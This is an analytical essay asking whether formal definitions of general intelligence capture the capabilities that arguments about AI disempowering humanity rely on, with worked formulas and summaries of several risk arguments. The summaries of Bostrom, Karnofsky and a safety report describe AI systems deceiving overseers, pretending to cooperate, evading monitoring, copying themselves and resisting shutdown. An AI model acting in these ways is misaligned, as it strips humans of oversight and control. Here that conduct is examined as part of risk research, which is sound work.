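# Formal definitions of general intelligence and whether arguments about AI disempowering humanity depend on them

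## The question and the concepts it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle a wide range of problems, unlike one that only plays chess or sorts photographs. Several researchers have tried to define this loose idea mathematically. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) scores a system by its expected reward across every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Hutter had earlier described AIXI, an ideal agent that attains the highest score on this scale but that no real computer could run. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes measuring how much skill at unfamiliar tasks a system gains per unit of prior knowledge and experience. In a separate literature, researchers argue that advanced AI could disempower humanity, meaning that humanity as a whole would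 lastingly lose the ability to decide its own future. Those arguments need some premise about what the AI systems can do. A formal definition of general intelligence seems a natural way to state that premise, but how well it works depends on whether it picks out the property that makes a system dangerous.

Two imaginary systems show why this is open to doubt. The first breaks into computer networks better than any human team but is poor at everything else. It cannot plan a budget, hold a conversation or learn a new board game. The second has almost no skills yet, but it can learn any of them with a small fraction of the practice a person would need. The second system is much more intelligent on Chollet's measure, but the first is more dangerous today. In a month, the second might be more dangerous because of the skills it had learned by then.

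It is not obvious whether an argument about disempowerment concerns the hacker or the learner. Hacking is a power-conferring task, one that gives significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level, so the hacker already has an ability that the learner lacks. But a system that can only break into networks may have no way to keep control of what it finds there once the owners try to shut it out. The learner might acquire the means to do so, provided that someone gives it the chance to practise.

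### What disempowerment means

Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), gives one of the fullest versions of the argument. It describes misaligned systems, whose objectives lead them to behave in ways their designers did not intend, seeking power on a scale that permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the argument with the same outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make permanence part of the definition. Humanity is disempowered only if it loses both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic mechanism for getting that influence back. People might survive this, and even prosper. Handing decisions to machines is not disempowerment as long as people can take them back.

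Carlsmith contrasts AI systems that seek power with ordinary accidents such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns. The damage from an ordinary accident may be terrible, but it is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up, as a strategically capable system that seeks power would. Carlsmith thinks this is why humans might fail to contain the problem, since systems that do not seek power can do only the harm their existing power allows and will not resist correction.

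Misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, is a cause, and disempowerment can be its result, so a single case can involve both. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse can begin with a system working exactly as its makers intended. A small group that used such a system to take permanent control would have disempowered everyone else. Whether that counts as a loss by humanity as a whole depends on how one defines such a loss, and the power-seeking argument does not address the case. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) noted that some risks are neither accidents nor misuse, such as the destabilising effect that AI might have on nuclear deterrence.

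*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario built entirely from structural causes like these. Firms, states and cultural institutions replace human labour and judgement with cheaper machine alternatives, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen without any system plotting or any jump in capabilities. The outcome is the same as Carlsmith's, but it requires AI systems that can competently replace workers and officials, rather than systems that can win a contest with humanity.

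Both "disempowerment" and "loss of control" are ambiguous. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies "situational disempowerment", in which a conversation with a chatbot distorts a user's picture of reality or leads them to judgements and actions that are not authentically their own. This affects individuals and can be temporary. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most writers use "loss of control" to mean losing control of an AI system. It argues that what ultimately matters is losing control of things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. Writers often imply that the first kind of loss leads to the second without showing how. The paper also argues that disruption by AI far below superhuman level can cause the second kind.

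### Agents, environments and reward

Most of the vocabulary in the formal accounts comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. An *agent* is whatever chooses actions, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on and receives signals from. In each cycle the agent receives an *observation* and a *reward* from the environment, then acts. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. Legg and Hutter wanted a framework that would fit systems without language, so they used rewards in place of instructions, as people do when they train dogs. A dog works out what its trainer wants from which behaviour earns a treat.

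Their example is a coin game. The player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up when two coins land. A correct guess earns one dollar and a wrong guess earns nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses 1 earns an average of 50 cents a round and a player who always guesses 2 earns 25 cents. If each coin instead lands heads four times in five, two heads come up 64% of the time and one head only 32%. A good player would notice this after some rounds and switch to guessing 2.

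A *policy* is the agent's complete rule for acting. Legg and Hutter write it as π, where π(aₖ | o₁r₁a₁ … oₖrₖ) is the probability that the agent takes action aₖ after that whole history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment, written μ, is a rule of the same form that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Neither rule specifies how the agent or environment works internally, so a neural network and a person pressing buttons on a keyboard both have policies in this sense.

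The *expected value* of a policy in an environment is the total reward it would collect on average, over all the ways the interaction might go, each weighted by its probability:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

An agent's total reward depends on how long one counts. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that spends 80 cycles exploring, at 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads by 936 to 900. As with the hacker and the learner, which agent is better, and perhaps which is more dangerous, can depend on the period chosen.

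### Complexity

Combining performance across infinitely many environments into a single score requires giving each environment a weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, so they need a measure of simplicity that does not depend on human taste.

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A *universal* Turing machine can run any program that any other such machine can run, much as one laptop can run a spreadsheet or imitate an old games console. Fix one universal machine U. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x of zeros and ones is then the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

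K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion zeros is very long but has low complexity, because a few lines of code can print a zero a trillion times. The shortest program for a trillion digits from coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as one that contains all the digits and an instruction to print them. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so most long strings cannot have a much shorter program. Fewer than one in a thousand have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

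The choice of U has a limited effect on K. If another universal machine needs a program of q bits to imitate U, then switching to it adds at most q bits to the complexity of any string, however long. A more serious difficulty is that no algorithm can compute K for every string. Finding a program that outputs a string proves that the string's complexity is at most the program's length, but no procedure can always determine whether a shorter one exists.

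The same measure applies to environments, since a program can describe the probability rule μ. An environment can be complex in this sense and still be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine one whose intricate structure makes it highly complex, but which gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing performs perfectly.

### Skill and the ability to acquire skill

Psychologists have long distinguished what people can do, which Raymond Cattell called crystallised intelligence, from how readily they learn, which he called fluid intelligence. Whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on which kind is meant, because the child adapts fast and the adult makes fewer mistakes. Legg and Hutter treat the difference as one of time scale. Someone may solve a hard problem at once only because of experience, or may solve it eventually just by patiently trying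 many things. In their view, intelligence lies in learning as quickly as the problem permits.

In people, skill and the ability to learn go together closely enough that the distinction seldom matters. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who could learn chess can presumably learn other things. Chollet's central observation is that this inference fails for machines, because their builders can produce skill by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying enormous quantities of training data. In the extreme case, a program stores a dense sample of the situations that a video game can produce, each with the right response, and looks up the nearest match. It may play superbly, but it will be useless at any other game. Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of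 play. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

It is less clear how much this matters for danger. Chollet grants that performance at a task is the right thing to measure when that task, as specified, is all one wants from the system. Someone worried about network intrusions might say the same of hacking, because a hospital loses its records either way, whether the intruder's skill came from insight or from a lot of data. The reply is that people would respond to a bid for lasting control, and skill that comes from a lot of data is weakest where the situation has changed. Carlsmith, whose own condition concerns performance, complains that the usual contrast between AGI and "narrow" AI too easily confuses learning tasks with performing them.

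### Definitions, tests and proxies

A definition fixes what a word refers to, and a test is a procedure for finding out whether, or how far, something fits the definition. Legg and Hutter explain the difference with the example of randomness. On the standard definition, an infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians run a finite battery of checks, and a sequence that passes may still contain a pattern. If randomness were defined as passing the battery, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence designed to pass, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that the definition should stay strict and that researchers should work on finding better tests.

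A proxy is a quantity that predicts the property of interest without being that property. Intelligence test scores, for example, predict school results, which makes them useful to schools whatever they ultimately measure. A proxy established in one population, under one set of conditions, may fail in others. Chess skill is a proxy for general ability among humans, but Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing except play chess. A measure of general intelligence could fail as a definition of the dangerous property and still be a useful proxy for it in the AI systems that companies build, but only evidence about those systems could show whether it is.

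### Four tests for a definition

Rival definitions of AGI can classify the same system in opposite ways because they measure different quantities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under five families of definition, the claim that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the result is more an illustration than a finding. The paper's useful advice is to ask what a concept must do, then check which candidates can do it. Here, the concept must identify the ability that a disempowerment argument requires, and four questions test whether a candidate does so.

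A measure is *sufficient* if a high score implies the dangerous ability. The quick learner is a possible counterexample to Chollet's measure, since it scores high but can do nothing dangerous before it has practiced. A measure that isn't sufficient raises false alarms. A measure is *necessary* if a low score rules the ability out, and the hacker is a counterexample if its one skill is enough. A measure that isn't necessary gives false reassurance, which is worse than a false alarm when the harm would be permanent. Few candidates will clearly meet both conditions. Carlsmith had yet to hear of a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient, and doubted that one exists. He set his own cautiously, so it includes some systems that may not be very threatening.

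A measure with no usable threshold could still rank systems correctly. *Ordering* is the question of whether higher scores go with more danger. They can do so even if intelligence has many dimensions. Carlsmith remarks that the quality of a house has many dimensions too, and a mansion can still be better to live in. But the weighting can go wrong. Legg and Hutter describe a very simple program that keeps a table of which action has led to reward after which observation, follows the table nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. It ranks above Deep Blue on their scale because it gains a little in almost every environment, while Deep Blue gains in one. That seems right as a ranking of generality, but the scale would also rank this harmless program above a superhuman hacking system as narrow as Deep Blue.

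A definition is *measurable* if someone can learn a system's score before deploying it. Definitions that use Kolmogorov complexity are hard to measure because its exact value cannot be computed, and an approximation may not behave like the original. For definitions based on dangerous tasks, a laboratory result may be out of date by the time it matters because, as Carlsmith notes, the power a given skill brings can shift dramatically as technology and society change.

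A definition could fail all four tests and still serve its own purpose well. Chollet offered his as a "North Star" for research on flexible AI and a basis for new benchmarks, and denied that it was the "one true" definition. Legg and Hutter wanted researchers to be able to compare new learning algorithms on a single scale, from an agent that acts at random up to AIXI.

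## What disempowerment arguments assume AI systems can do

Writers on disempowerment differ widely in how they describe the abilities AI systems would need. Some imagine a mind that surpasses people at everything. Others list particular tasks, or imagine an enormous workforce of roughly human ability. A definition of general intelligence could fit one of these premises but not the others, so the wording of each matters.

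### Surpassing people at everything

The oldest version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultra-intelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

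The definition covers every intellectual activity, but the argument uses only the design of AI systems. A machine that did this better than any engineer would start the same process even if it could not write a sonnet or run an election campaign. The argument also assumes that improvements do not become harder to find too quickly. If each one were much harder to find than the last, progress by a machine slightly better than its designers would soon slow. An intelligence explosion would not by itself disempower anyone, because people might still be able to control the machines.

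The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the best-known successor to this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Carlsmith quotes the book's definition of superintelligence, which requires an intellect to be far better than people at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest". When Bostrom explains how such an intellect might take control, however, he turns to a list of tasks, which he calls cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives six:

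- intelligence amplification, or improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
- hacking, to take over hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, to create military force or surveillance
- economic productivity, to pay for the rest

Bostrom's superpowers involve tasks close to those Carlsmith would later describe as power-conferring, but Bostrom sets a much higher standard. A system has a superpower only if its ability at the task substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so two rivals cannot both have the same one. A system could also lose a superpower because others improved, even if its own ability stayed the same. For example, the best AI attacker would lose its hacking superpower if every important network acquired an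 equally capable AI defender.

A system need not start with all six superpowers. Bostrom suggests that a system with strong skill at AI research might build the social skills it lacks. In his scenario, researchers first make a "seed" AI that gradually takes over the work of improving itself and may acquire the missing superpowers along the way. It then prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and later acts in the open. The system may therefore start with much narrower abilities than the definition of superintelligence requires and gain the breadth during the scenario.

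Bostrom also considers how much ability a "wise singleton" would need, meaning an internally coordinated agent that has no opponents, is patient and is careful about risks to its survival. He thinks current human intelligence would be enough for such an agent to eventually take over much of the accessible universe. The threshold is this low because the agent has no competition, whereas an agent with capable rivals would need to be more skilled than they are.

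The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a comparable gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size and complexity that preceded humanity's rise. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate.

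I think Davis's objection has force against a direct inference from intelligence to power.

 It has less force against the list of superpowers, because a system that beats the rest of civilisation at strategy, hacking and weapons research is powerful almost by definition. But the list then assumes what the inference was supposed to establish, namely that greater intelligence would bring those skills. (*Superintelligence* may also shift between meanings of the word: *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* counts three.)

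### Power-conferring tasks, planning and awareness

Carlsmith's version has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and a deadline of 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with certain dangerous properties.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
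4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that have a high impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

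The first premise, about capability, combines three properties. A system has *advanced capability* if it is better than the best humans at "some set of tasks" that confer power. It does *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

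"Some set of tasks" is a much weaker requirement than "virtually all domains". Carlsmith says his condition does not require human-level AI, superintelligence or AGI. The "system" may even be many smaller interacting systems, as long as together they almost fully automate the tasks. He favours a stricter threshold, which requires machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he doubts that the threat depends on reaching it.

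Requiring both planning and strategic awareness excludes many systems that perform well. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, counts as a planner because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. But its model covers only the board, so it cannot represent what would happen if someone tried to switch it off. A strategically aware system could predict this about as well as a person could, and would use the prediction in its planning. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request may not be a planner, because it need not have chosen the plan as a means to any objective.

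Carlsmith includes these properties because his explanation of power-seeking depends on them. Power helps with many objectives, which gives an agent a reason to seek it, but only a system that plans and understands power can act on that reason. He does not assume that the system can modify itself or keep learning after deployment, so a system that learned nothing new could meet all three conditions.

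Companies might also automate tasks that confer power without building such planners. Carlsmith notes that translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require strategic awareness, and that specialised systems may need it less. Advanced capabilities could then be widespread without the danger he describes, unless the specialised systems together planned strategically.

### Prediction and steering

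In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They divide intelligence into two kinds of work, "predicting the world and steering it" (Matthan, *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, 2025), rather than starting from a list of tasks. Predicting is guessing accurately what will happen. Steering is taking the actions that lead to a chosen outcome, as people do when they follow directions to a destination.

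Prediction has a standard mathematical measure, which the book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, describes. If a forecaster gave probability p to what actually happened, the score is the logarithm of p:

score = log₂ p

A forecaster who was certain of the right answer scores 0, the best possible score. One who gave it 50% scores −1, and one who gave it only 1% scores about −6.6. The rule rewards honesty about uncertainty. If it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who always gives a 70% chance of rain averages about −0.88 a day, while one who always gives 90% averages about −1.10. According to the supplement, developers train AI systems to predict by rewarding them in this way.

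The argument depends more on steering than on forecasting, because a system that only forecasts does not take anything from anyone. Steering also makes the premise broad. A system that is better than people at bringing about outcomes in general can use hacking, persuasion or research, whichever works, and nobody needs to know in advance which it will use. Carlsmith treats planning as a separate condition, but here pursuing an outcome is part of intelligence.

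Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* disputes the connection between prediction and steering. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two blend together, because a system may need to run experiments to predict the physical world well. The article replies that running experiments would make a weather model more accurate but would not thereby let it control the weather. This is a good reason not to infer dangerous steering from accurate prediction. The article also observes that markets predict and steer, so they too would count as intelligent. That would be a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares if they claimed that any amount of prediction and steering is dangerous, but their book's claim is about systems that do both at a superhuman level.

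### Very many systems of human ability

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that even "merely human-level" AI systems could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they coordinated. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

His numbers come from a comparison between the cost of developing a system and the cost of running it. Training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the developer can reuse the training hardware to run many copies at once:

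number of copies = computing power used in training ÷ computing power needed to run one copy for a year

Karnofsky uses estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036. He calculates that several hundred million copies could then run for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could do research that made each copy cheaper to run, which might raise their number into the billions.

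"Human-level" is still a demanding condition, because Karnofsky assumes each system can do anything that a person working remotely from a computer could do. He lowers the level of skill but not the breadth. Carlsmith requires better-than-human performance, but only on some tasks.

Karnofsky expects that if people tried to switch off the servers, a large population of AI systems would probably find some way to protect itself, for instance by recruiting human allies or hiding what it was doing, though he admits the details are speculative. One objection is that many companies and governments would have their own AI systems, which would balance one another. He answers that the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. That holds only if the systems take the same side, since several hundred million copies would not amount to one army if those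 belonging to different companies opposed one another. Karnofsky assumes this coordination to ask what would follow from it, and leaves the reasons for expecting it to other essays.

### Replacing people across institutions

Karnofsky is less worried about mass unemployment or propaganda. He thinks civilisation is robust, because it has survived world wars and dramatic changes in values without seeming to come close to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this record will continue. Even the worst regimes and ideologies of the past depended on people to work, fight and believe in them, and would eventually collapse if they failed to support basic human needs, but AI could remove that dependence.

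"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If machines do the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, who then have less to spend and gain nothing by threatening to strike. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. These problems reinforce one another, since companies that gain economic power can use it to influence the laws and public opinion that might have restrained them.

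Kulveit and colleagues assume that there will be "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", including decision-making, art and companionship. These alternatives need not be better than humans to be competitive. They note that people already use AI to produce stories and pictures because it is cheap and can personalise the results, even where the best humans do better work. AI would therefore need less skill than in Carlsmith's argument, which compares it with the best humans, but it would have to perform far more functions. The wide range matters because people moved to other work when earlier machines took over weaving or arithmetic. They can keep doing so, and retain some bargaining power, as long as there is enough work that machines do not do.

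Disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose business to firms that do not, and an AI system can be copied for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. The process may even look like success, because people could grow richer through investments or a basic income while losing influence over what the economy produces.

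The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that accounts of gradual disempowerment share. If progress stopped while important work still required people, people would keep some leverage. But the argument does not require any one system to reach a particular level of capability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, and lists the competence of the AI systems as "variable".

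### Escaping human oversight

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, survey the evidence on loss of control without arguing that it will happen. They distinguish *active* scenarios, in which AI systems act to undermine human control, from *passive* ones, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they lose control without any such action. The passive kind is close to gradual disempowerment. For the active kind, the report gives a table of seven relevant capabilities, which it describes as non-exhaustive:

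- agentic capabilities, meaning acting autonomously and carrying out plans despite obstacles
- deception, or systematically producing false beliefs in others
- theory of mind, or inferring what people believe and want
- situational awareness, such as knowing whether a test is under way
- oversight evasion, or getting round or disabling monitoring
- persuasion
- autonomous replication and adaptation, or creating and maintaining copies or variants of itself

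Most of the capabilities in the report's table concern avoiding detection or staying in operation. Bostrom's list, by contrast, includes technology research and economic productivity, which a system would need to build up its own power. A system could therefore be good at everything in the table and still be unable to win a lasting contest with humanity. It would be hard to catch or shut down, which is a serious but smaller problem.

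The table does not set a threshold either. Bengio and colleagues say that experts disagree about "exactly what combination or level of capabilities would be required", and that capabilities may interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand well. Nobody can tell whether a system is dangerous just from knowing that it has five of the seven capabilities. Experiments would also be needed to find out whether present systems have these capabilities separately or together.

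Capability is only one of three conditions in the report. The system must also have a propensity to use its capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. A system with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if both use the same model.

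### What recurs

The table sets the capability premises side by side.

| Argument | Capability required | Breadth required | Must one system have it all? | Goals and planning required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Far surpassing any human intellectually | All intellectual activities by definition, but the key step uses only machine design | One machine is enough to start the process | Not in the definition |
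| Bostrom | Superintelligence, with skills that exceed those of the rest of civilisation | Virtually all domains by definition, but a few skills may produce the others | Usually one system | Yes |
| Carlsmith | Beating the best humans at power-conferring tasks | Some set of such tasks | No, many smaller systems can combine | Yes, with strategic awareness |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superhuman prediction and steering | Broad, with no fixed list of tasks | Usually one system | Yes, as part of steering |
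| Karnofsky | Human-level ability in enormous numbers | Anything a remote worker can do | No, the power lies in the whole population | Yes, with coordination |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Competitive replacements for people | Almost all societal functions | No | No common goal or plan |
| Bengio and colleagues, active scenarios | Evading oversight and resisting attempts to regain control | A combination that experts dispute | Usually one system | Yes |

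Nearly all of these premises compare AI with human opponents or competitors, but the opponents differ. Bostrom's system must outdo the rest of civilisation, Carlsmith's must outdo the best humans, and the systems in Kulveit and colleagues' account need only outdo the workers they replace. Carlsmith observes that the most powerful human actors are groups equipped with technology, so a system that beats the best individual hacker might still lose to a well-equipped security agency. An absolute test score is therefore not enough to determine whether a system is dangerous.

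The AI systems must also be able to do enough different things to finish what they start. If a plan has ten necessary steps and a system has an independent 95% chance of completing each, it has about a 60% chance of completing the plan. If it is certain to complete nine steps but has only a 5% chance of completing the tenth, its chance of completing the plan is 5%. A serious gap therefore matters more than how many fields the system has mastered. The system might fill a gap by learning the missing skill, as Bostrom imagines, or by relying on other AI systems or human allies. People disagree about whether a system with one outstanding skill could do this. For gradual disempowerment, the gaps are the jobs that still need people.

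A plan to take control must also succeed despite people's attempts to stop it. Bostrom counts overcoming opposition as part of strategizing, and Bengio and colleagues count pursuing goals despite obstacles among agentic capabilities. This need not involve learning new skills, because a system with a good enough model of people could anticipate their responses and plan for them. Carlsmith can therefore describe an adversary without assuming that it keeps learning. In the gradual case, competition can defeat resistance without any AI system responding to it. If one firm decides to keep its human staff, a rival without that expense can take its customers.

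Scale is the requirement furthest from the usual idea of intelligence. Karnofsky's argument requires hundreds of millions of AI copies, Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires machines throughout the economy, and Carlsmith's allows for many systems whose power-seeking adds up. How many copies can run depends on the price of computing power and who controls it. The owner of a program that costs a dollar an hour to run might run a million copies, but might struggle to run even one if it cost a million dollars an hour. The program is equally skilled in both cases, but only the cheap version could replace a workforce or outnumber an army.

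## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, looked for what the definitions had in common, and arrived at this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities like reasoning, memory and creativity, which the definition does not mention, so a machine that reached its goals by means no human has would still count as intelligent.

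This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares call steering, and it looks like a promising capability premise, since a system that could achieve almost any goal almost anywhere could presumably take power if that served its goal. The idea is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, places human-level AI and superintelligence on a single continuum of machine intelligence, with Hutter's theory of an ideal agent at the far end.

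### From the definition to the formula

The environment sets the agent's goal through rewards instead of instructions. If it rewards checkmate, the agent has to win at chess, and if it rewards finding the way out of a maze, the agent has to navigate. Legg and Hutter preferred this to building a goal into the agent, which would have limited it to that goal.

One problem is how to add up rewards that arrive at different times. Researchers often use discounting, which multiplies a reward i cycles ahead by γⁱ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and about 0.004 if it is 100 cycles away. An agent judged this way has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. A larger γ gives it reason to plan further ahead, but for any value of γ, some tasks require planning further still. For example, looking five moves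 ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

Legg and Hutter did not want the measure to depend on someone's choice of γ. They instead admit only environments whose total reward, over all time, never exceeds 1:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

An environment may give all its reward in the first cycle or none until the millionth, so the measure can cover long-term projects. The value of any agent in any environment now lies between 0, which is complete failure, and 1.

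Legg and Hutter define the "wide range of environments" as every environment whose probability rule a computer program can calculate. Events in these environments can still be random. For example, a short program can calculate the probabilities for fair coin tosses, even though no program can predict the results. Legg and Hutter considered admitting all probability rules, but some have no finite description, and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. They also point out that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense, so the restriction should not exclude the real world.

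Legg and Hutter justify the extra weight on simple environments with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is preferable. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of k, but its next number is 58. The correct answer on a test is 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

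An agent that follows Occam's razor will sometimes fail. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn. He hands over the note if the player answers "yes" and keeps it if the player answers "no". A sensible player soon answers "yes" every time. But the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who answers "yes" in the 13th round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might answer "no" in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard "yes" as the intelligent answer, because it is the one most likely to succeed given what the player knows.

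To turn this into numbers, they halve an environment's weight for every additional bit in its shortest program. An environment of complexity K(μ) has weight 2^(−K(μ)). They use only programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of a longer one, and this keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

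where Υ is the Greek capital upsilon and E is the set of computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. In words, one takes the agent's expected total reward in each environment, multiplies it by the environment's weight and adds up the results. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

### A worked example

Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 5 and 20 bits. A generalist does very well in the simplest one and fairly well in the next, but fails in the most complex. A specialist performs perfectly in the most complex environment and fails in the others.

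| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's value | Generalist's points | Specialist's value | Specialist's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.6 | 0.01875 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer network | 20 bits | 0.00000095 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00000095 |
| Total | | | | about 0.244 | | about 0.000001 |

The generalist scores about 250,000 times as much as the specialist. It would gain more by improving from 0.9 to 0.90001 in the coin game than by mastering the network. The complexities are invented, and describing a real computer network would take far more than 20 bits, so the real gap would be much wider.

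### How the measure ranks agents

Legg and Hutter check their formula by applying it to simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. It still gets some reward, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. The table learner described earlier mostly repeats the action that has brought the best rewards after the current observation. It scores higher than the random agent because nearly every environment has some regularity that it can use.

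The next agent's table covers the last two cycles. This agent can succeed in an environment that rewards only switching between "up" and "down", which the basic table learner cannot do because it does not track its own last action. An agent that also plans two steps ahead does better still. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each time, whereas climbing gives none but leads to a larger reward on the way down. Over the first two cycles, resting earns about 0.05 and climbing then sliding earns 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, except when it happens to climb at random. AIXI, the ideal agent, is at the top of the scale.

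Deep Blue ranks below even the basic table learner under this formula because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue misses trivial patterns in much simpler environments. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. An equally narrow hacking system would rank near the bottom for the same reason.

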